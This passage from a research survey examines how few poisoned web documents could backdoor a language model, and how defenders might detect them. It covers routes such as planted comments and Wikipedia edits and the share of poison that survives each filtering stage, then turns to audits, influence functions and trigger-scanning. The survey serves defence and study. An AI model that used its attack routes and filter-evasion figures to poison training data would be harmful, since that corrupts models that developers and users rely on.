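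Cost explains why most checks are simple. The rule-based stage for Dolma 3, including language identification and quality scoring, cost about $11,300, or less than five cents per million documents. At a hundredth of a cent per document, having a language model read the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication would cost nearly a million dollars. A leading developer could afford that, but the model would still miss many poisoned documents and flag some clean ones.

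A pipeline lowers the number of poisoned documents even if it cannot distinguish them from clean ones. If the first seven steps removed both at the same rate, about 38 of 250 poisoned documents would remain. That is probably too few for the attack to work, even though the poisoning rate would be unchanged. This protection is limited because well-written poisoned pages should survive more often than the average page, and an attacker can plant more of them.

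### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early work on how poison might enter a corpus focused on known sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses in how people assembled and shared web datasets.

The first attack affects datasets that contain links to pictures instead of the pictures themselves. The published list of links usually stays the same for years, while some of its domains expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can serve a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later uses it see different content.

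The second weakness, frontrunning, affects datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's official snapshot procedure visited articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before an article's turn could therefore enter the snapshot even if volunteers soon reversed it.

In early 2023, LAION, the nonprofit behind the image dataset LAION-5B, responded to the first weakness by computing cryptographic hashes for the dataset's images (LAION, 2024). A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. People who download the images can discard any whose hash no longer matches. This check takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the attack, but it accepts images that were already poisoned when LAION computed their hashes.

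Hashes also don't protect against unwanted Wikipedia edits that are already in the snapshot when it is hashed. Waiting before including new edits would help more, because volunteers would have time to reverse vandalism. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3's source pool, so most poisoned pages would have to come from the rest of the web.

### HALFLIFE

Graf and colleagues studied that wider route in July 2026. They asked how often text that an outsider adds to somebody else's web page would survive into a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

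P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep the page).

Each probability applies only to pages that have passed the earlier stages. To estimate the first probability, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. They then worked on saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. They replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through tools from the Dolma 3 pipeline.

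| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference in this test. At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues think this is feasible with automated commenting.

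The filters removed 94.5 percent of the pages with planted comments and 92.8 percent of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The ratio is 1.02, barely better than chance, so the pipeline discarded pages for reasons that had little to do with the planted text. This is expected when filters score a whole document and the planted comment is a few dozen words long.

The 3.4 percent is probably too high an estimate of where an outsider can post. Graf and colleagues separately counted comment sections and found that only 23 percent of the pages had forms that accepted comments without an account. Counting only these pages would lower the overall figure to about 0.03 percent and raise the number of attempts to more than 800,000. Spam protection and moderators would raise that number further, though an attacker could lower it by creating accounts. The filtering figures come from a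 single pipeline, and commercial developers may use stricter filters.

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13 percent, which is a share of crawled pages, with Wikipedia's 0.067 percent, which is a share of documents after filtering. This comparison also needs some care because the pipeline discards most crawled pages. If someone did post on every available page, pages with planted comments could make up more than 0.13 percent of what remains.

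#### Effects on the trained model

The team also trained small language models on text containing comments that favoured one company over a competitor. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with 0.001 percent of tokens poisoned, preferred the favoured company in 63.7 percent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After instruction training on clean data, the gap narrowed to 53.6 versus 51.3 percent. A difference this small could be chance, since each score averages only 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of companies.

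#### Rewriting and advertisements

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to improve their style, and this rephrasing also destroys many backdoors. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the pages paragraph by paragraph.

| Planted content | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
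| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

If 250 gibberish documents went through this rewriting process, about three would keep the poison. Rewriting requires no detector or knowledge of the trigger. But it is designed to preserve meaning, so false claims mostly survive. A developer who also trains on the original pages would reintroduce the triggers.

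HALFLIFE also ruled out online advertising as a route, which had seemed plausible because ad networks let an outsider place content on many sites at once without the site owners approving each advertisement. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but three quarters displayed their content in a separate frame that text extraction cannot read. Some slots did contain readable text, but advertisers had not written any of it.

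Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing snapshots of the same page over time. A developer using the Dolma 3 pipeline would have to compare snapshots before the pipeline removes near-duplicates, because it keeps only the newest version. These measures do not have to recognise poison because they use information about where text came from, which cannot be determined from a short, plausible comment alone.

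### Corpus statistics and search tools

The simplest way to audit a corpus is to count things in it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured, among other things, how much personal information and toxic language several public corpora contain. It found about 201 million email addresses in mC4-en, the English part of a large web corpus.

Even these counts contain errors. In four corpora, at least 92 percent of the matches for email addresses were correct, compared with only 43 to 56 percent for IP addresses. An IP address identifies a computer on a network, but a software version number such as 3.0.0.0 looks just like one. Both searches had an exact format to look for, which a search for an unknown poison would lack.

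Summary statistics also hide small groups. If 250 toxic documents enter a corpus of a billion, the toxic share rises by at most 0.000025 percentage points. To find them, an auditor would have to look at individual documents.

Search indexes make auditing much easier when the auditor has a phrase in mind. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. This places all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can count them without reading the corpus. In RedPajama, a public training corpus, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

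The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens. Xu, Liu and Choi (2025) present a more compact version in *Infini-gram mini*. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one large computer, and estimate that 75 such computers would take 19 hours. Their system can also retrieve the documents that contain a phrase. Storage and computing time are therefore no longer serious obstacles to searching a web-scale corpus.

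It is hard for an auditor to know what to search for. The index in *Infini-gram* covers at least 2 quadrillion different sequences of tokens. An auditor could list every phrase that occurs a few hundred times, but the list would also include company slogans, song lyrics and error messages. A search index is most useful after someone has found a suspicious phrase by other means.

### Reading documents at random

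An auditor without a phrase or a list can draw documents at random and read them. If a share *p* of the corpus is poison, the probability of meeting at least one poison among *m* documents is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one poisoned document, a random sample must contain about 3/*p* documents, where *p* is the fraction of documents that are poisoned. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the sample must contain about 12 million. One person checking one document a minute would need about 96 working years to review them.

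| Poisons in a billion documents | Documents to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 250 | 12 million |
| 2,500 | 1.2 million |
| 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

Reading a few thousand documents is therefore a reasonable check for poison at a rate of 0.1 percent, the rate Hu and colleagues used in most of their experiments on agents. But it is almost useless for detecting a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus. Even an auditor who read a million documents would have only a 22 percent chance of finding any of 250 poisoned ones.

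Sorting the corpus first does not help unless the auditor knows where to look. Dolma 3's developers divide their web text into 480 groups by topic and quality. Suppose a billion documents were split equally among 480 groups, and all 250 poisoned documents were in one of them. An auditor who read 25,000 randomly chosen documents from that group would have a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one poisoned document. But an auditor who did not know which group to choose would have to read 25,000 from each, or 12 million in total, about as many as without sorting.

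The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned document they read. The language-model judge that Furukawa and Oprea tested detected 4 percent of their poisoned samples. With that recall, a judge would have to screen about 300 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. At its false positive rate of about 5 percent, it would also flag about 15 million clean documents.

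### The audit of LAION-5B

One audit did find material this rare in a web-scale dataset. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. The dataset lists about 5.8 billion images from the web, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

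404 Media reports that the audit found 3,226 suspected images and that outside experts validated 1,008 of them. LAION gives the same validated figure. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports 1,673, which neither of the other accounts supports. The validated images made up 0.000017 percent of the dataset, or one in 5.8 million. The 250 poisons in a billion documents are slightly more common, at one in four million.

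Thiel's audit compared the dataset with hashes of abuse images that child protection organisations had already identified, so it did not need to define what an unusual image looks like. Cryptographic hashes match only identical files. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computes a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. These comparisons produce very few false positives, so they work even when only one image in millions is a match.

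Thiel also looked for images that were not on the lists, using nearest-neighbour searches, which look for images with similar representations, and classifiers that recognise the type of content. These produced many new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection did the validation.

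The search began with a tip. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that an outside party had noticed problematic content and had been unable to get anyone to act. Axios reported that developers had been mentioning some of the images in online forums since April 2023, eight months before the study appeared.

#### The clean-up

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version the following August. To find the links to remove, it took the image hashes it had computed in response to Carlini and colleagues' study and compared them with 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations and another list from Thiel. The three lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, with some overlap. LAION removed all 2,236 distinct links, including the 1,008 from the audit, without needing to open the images.

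LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the links to material known to its partners, since many of the links probably no longer worked. The dataset could contain more such material, because a hash list can only identify images that someone has already reported. The audit's count of 3,226 suspected images is higher, and it included images that outside experts had not validated.

The same clean-up shows how much less precise a classifier is. LAION had filtered the original dataset before release, but the filter missed these images. For the new version, LAION also removed 65 million pairs in which the image scored very high on its automatic measure of unsafe content and the caption contained suspicious words. Even if all 2,236 known links had been among them, only one in 29,000 removed pairs would have been a known match. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended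 that developers use hash lists from expert organisations.

No comparable list exists for a new poison, because its makers have not published it and nobody can compute its hash until someone has identified a copy. Text poisons can also differ in every document, so a hash of one would not match the others. The audit's second stage is more relevant, because an auditor who has confirmed one poisoned sample can sensibly look for more among its neighbours and in text containing any phrases they share.

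### Official guidance

NIST lists Region of Non-Interest as a method for cleaning training data. It tests each sample and rejects it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. NIST presents this as a defence against attacks that make a model worse in general, and it makes sense for that purpose. But a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so the test would accept the poisoned samples. Repeating the test for billions of documents would also be impractical.

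NIST also suggests protecting a dataset against tampering once it is clean. In slides from 2025, Vassilev, who helped write NIST's guide, warns that poisoning about 0.001 percent of the data can cause failures. That would be 10,000 poisoned documents in a billion, 40 times the number in the running example.

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives more detailed advice on handling data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance tells organisations not to assume that web-scale datasets are clean, and to verify "as much as possible" that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before storing it. It also recommends hashes, digital signatures, a tamper-proof record of where each item came from, and certificates from suppliers.

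BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* reports that the agencies say poisoning some web-scale datasets can cost as little as $60, and that they recommend curators check hashes and regularly collect the data again. These measures address split-view poisoning, but they don't help if a comment or page was already poisoned when the curator first collected it, because a hash or signature shows only that nobody has changed the data since.

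CPO Magazine says that screening everything for malicious material is not really possible at web scale, which is true if screening means reading each document carefully. Dolma 3's developers ran automatic checks on 250 billion documents at little cost, but those checks cannot show that the resulting dataset is free of poisoned samples.

The agencies' request on certificates is more realistic, since suppliers need only certify that their data contain no *known* compromised material. A supplier can check this the way LAION did, provided somebody keeps a list. Specialised organisations have built such lists for child abuse images over many years. A shared register of confirmed poisons would make the certificates more meaningful, although it would cover only attacks that someone had already discovered.

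### What developers disclose, and known cases

Outsiders can examine only what developers publish. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier version of the Dolma corpus, reviewed what was public about the training data of several leading models. It could report "next to nothing" about Claude's. Meta had excluded websites with a lot of personal information from Llama 2's data, but had not named the sites. In 2024, LAION made a similar complaint about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and about companies that release a model's weights but not its data.

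The open pipelines of 2025 and 2026 are far better documented. *FineWeb2*'s developers released their code and a version of the dataset from before filtering, so others can study what the filters removed. But *Olmo 3*, *K2-V2* and *CuraWeb* describe no step that searches web text for planted samples. The steps they describe for web text deal with language, quality, duplication, unwanted sites and, in one case, personal data.

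Commercial developers may well screen for poison without saying so, since a public description would help attackers test their samples against the screening. Anthropic's argument that poisoning somewhat favours defenders is not evidence of which checks a company runs or what share of poisons they would catch. Even with a detailed list of checks, we would not know that share unless someone planted poisoned samples and measured how many the checks caught.

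None of these audits and pipeline reports describes a confirmed case of someone deliberately planting a backdoor in a commercial model's training data. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments, and the birthday-cake backdoor in CC3M appears accidental. The closest case is the anti-crawler text that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, but that was in the raw archive, and the text may not have survived curation or changed a model.

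The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The abuse images in LAION-5B were found because the dataset was public, outsiders noticed some of them, and experts already had lists to compare against. All three conditions may be absent for a new backdoor in a commercial model's private corpus, which the developer may be the only one able to inspect.

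## Working back from a trained model to the poisoned data

An auditor who searches a corpus for planted text has to guess what that text looks like. A developer who has already seen the model misbehave can look for the training samples that caused that output, ranking samples by their effect on it instead of by how unusual they are. This ranking could put a well-written poisoned page near the top and should put a harmless page of serial numbers near the bottom.

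### Influence functions

Measuring each sample's effect by leaving it out, as in Feldman's definition of memorisation, would take a billion training runs for a billion documents. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result without retraining, using a method from robust statistics:

change in loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(sample).

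The left side is how much the model's loss on the observed output would rise if the sample had been missing from training. A large positive value means that the sample made the output more likely. The terms on the right are:

- *n*, the number of training samples.
- *g*(sample), the gradient of the loss on the training sample. It has one number per parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the loss.
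- *g*(output), the same for the observed output.
- *H*, the Hessian, a table that describes how the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters. Its inverse gives more weight to changes that would hardly affect the loss on the rest of the training data.

The score is high when training on the sample moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the output more likely. The weighting may help with a trigger that never occurs in clean text, because clean documents barely constrain how the model responds to it.

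For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. But the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of large networks. The Hessian is also far too big to compute, since it would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries for a model with 13 billion parameters.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how they vary across samples. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with much smaller tables.

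### How accurate the rankings are

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different parts of the data, and measured how well each method's scores predicted the results, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect prediction.

| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
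| MAGIC | The model's state throughout training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly exact because it works back through every training step. Quirke and colleagues also applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens hurt the model's performance on biosecurity questions about 21 times as much as removing a random 10%. The largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 2,000 times as many tokens.

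Even a method with a low correlation may rank the right samples highest. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that taught a grammatical rule or fact. They checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the kind they had removed. The best results for the four grammatical rules ranged from 30 to 86 percent, and the best for facts was 35 percent. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were related to the query, such as ones mentioning Paris but not France.

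Even three poisoned examples in ten results would be excellent for an investigator, who can find others by searching for a phrase they share. However, the team scored a sample of five million sentences to save computing time. Sampling doesn't work for very rare poisons, because a random five million documents out of a billion would include only one or two of 250 poisoned ones.

Keyword search found all ten relevant sentences for one of the grammatical rules and matched the best influence method on another. An investigator who knows the trigger phrase should therefore search for it first. Influence scores are more useful when the trigger is a topic or a style, or when nobody can tell which part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

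Tests on planted backdoors have used a far higher share of poisoned data than a web corpus is likely to contain. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 5 percent of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar, while a method that also used the model's representations identified the poisons almost perfectly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a poisoning rate of 10 percent. Neither paper shows how well these methods would rank 250 poisons among a billion documents.

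### When 250 samples share the effect

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one sample were removed from its training data. When 250 poisoned samples teach the same trigger, the effect of removing any one of them is close to zero, as is its memorisation score.

Quirke and colleagues note that their methods assume the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. This assumption can fail badly for a backdoor. Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned samples, and the attack works equally well with any number above 200 but fails below 100. Removing any one sample would change nothing, so the separate effects would add up to zero, but removing all 250 would eliminate the backdoor.

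The ranking may still be useful, since an investigator only needs the poisons to score higher than clean documents. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that the predicted effects of groups correlated well with the real ones on several datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off, but also showed that this correlation need not hold in general.

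Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, so that only their direction matters. This could help find poisoned samples that the model has learned so well that their gradients are small. But it ranks very short texts too highly. For questions about facts, 22 percent of the top-ranked sentences had no main verb, and many were little more than a place name and a date. A web corpus contains a huge number of such fragments.

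### Poison forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, avoided the problem by testing groups of samples. Their method starts from an input that the model got wrong and proceeds as follows:

1. For each training sample, estimate how the network's last layer would change if the network forgot that sample.
2. Use these estimates to divide the samples into two clusters.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network to forget one cluster while keeping what it learned from the rest.
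4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, discard the cluster as innocent.
5. Repeat with the remaining samples until there is nothing more to discard.

In one CIFAR-10 attack, the original network gave the attacker's label a probability of about 91 percent, calculated from the published losses. Unlearning a cluster of clean training data raised this to 98 percent, while unlearning the poisoned cluster cut it to 0.1 percent.

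Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the group method had a precision of at least 98.4 percent and a recall of at least 96.8 percent. Influence functions stayed below 69 percent on both measures for a CIFAR-10 backdoor. On ImageNet, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs, while the group method took less than four hours on one.

Most of the backdoor tests used a 10 percent poisoning rate, but one ImageNet attack used 0.01 percent, or about 128 of 1.28 million images. The method found 97.4 percent of the poisoned images with 99.3 percent precision, so it flagged about one clean image per investigation. That is a false positive rate below one in a million, far lower than SLOF's on web images.

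The comparison is somewhat favourable to forensics. This attack changes the label of one particular image by surrounding it with poisons in the network's representation, so an investigator who has the image already has a strong clue. The test also used labelled pictures and a network pretrained on clean data. Applying the method to a language model would take much more compute, because every round involves fine-tuning on the full dataset.

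Still, the result shows how much one known bad output can narrow the search. But someone has to see that output first, and ordinary users may never type a rare trigger by accident. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that questioning a trained model sometimes revealed that it had been poisoned, but this worked less well when a trigger hid the behaviour.

### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

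*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that doesn't need a known bad output. It relies on the fact that a model that has memorised poisoned examples may reproduce them, including the trigger.

The scanner gives a chatbot only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for choosing words. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and checks how each affects the model. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, become more certain of its next words and depart from its usual answer. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts.

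The team tried this on two backdoors. One made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the other made it write insecure code.

| | Fixed sentence | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training examples | About 1,300 of 2,600 | About 3,500 of 7,000 |
| Model size | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | About 4 billion and 8 billion parameters |
| Backdoored models detected | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

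The scanner raised no false alarms when it checked 13 clean models for fixed replies, but with so few models, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also needs a suitable test for each kind of behaviour. It detects a fixed reply when different questions suddenly get the same answer, but it needs a separate code checker to detect insecure code.

These results are hard to extend to web-scale poisoning because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of outputs on average, depending on the type of model. If a model instead produced poisoned text only as often as it occurred in training, at one document in four million, the chance of seeing the trigger in any of 510 outputs would be about 1 in 8,000. Strong memorisation could improve those odds, but poisoned web pages don't begin with chatbot formatting,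 so the defender would also have to guess a prompt that leads to them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and warn that their tests do not cover triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free generation on a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

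Qin, Hua and colleagues made the search easier by starting with knowledge of the hidden behaviour. They looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

If a scan recovers all or part of the trigger, a developer can search the corpus for it. But in one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that set off the behaviour and did not resemble the real trigger. That string revealed the backdoor but was no use for searching the corpus.

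### Costs, access and removal

The scanner needs only the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it. Tracing an output to its source also requires the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. MAGIC requires the training run as well, so outsiders can use it only for their own fine-tuning.

Computing a gradient for every document takes roughly as much compute as training on the corpus once. The developer can save the gradients for later investigations, but *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that each is as large as the model. Uncompressed gradients for a billion documents and a 13-billion-parameter model would fill about 26 million terabytes. Confirming the results also takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how models learn grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining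 to validate its attributions.

Once a developer has found poisoned samples, the most thorough remedy is to delete them and retrain. This is practical after fine-tuning but very expensive after pretraining. In a case described by Quirke and colleagues, researchers traced a fine-tuned model's broadly harmful behaviour to its training data. Filtering out the data responsible reduced the behaviour at least as much as using a leading classifier of harmful content. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores poorly predicted the effect of filtering on a language model.

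The search may also miss some poisons. TraceGuard missed 9 percent of them in one attack, which was enough to keep the backdoor working. Shan and colleagues found that the images their method missed hardly mattered. In an attack on face recognition, removing those images lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08 percent, compared with 1.02 percent for the same number of random poisons. The dataset was small, so each removal probably involved only about two images. The difference still makes sense, because a method that selects samples by their effect should mostly miss weak ones, whereas a filter based on appearance can miss strong ones.

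A developer who cannot afford to retrain can try to remove the backdoor from the existing model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one form of that training made the backdoor harder to detect. Knowing the trigger should help, because the developer can then train directly against the planted behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with their language-switching backdoor.

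Developers can also switch off the internal features that produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and suppressed a language-switching backdoor. Some features that reliably detected the trigger did not control the response, so developers have to test which ones to disable.

Any repair also has to work on variations of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.
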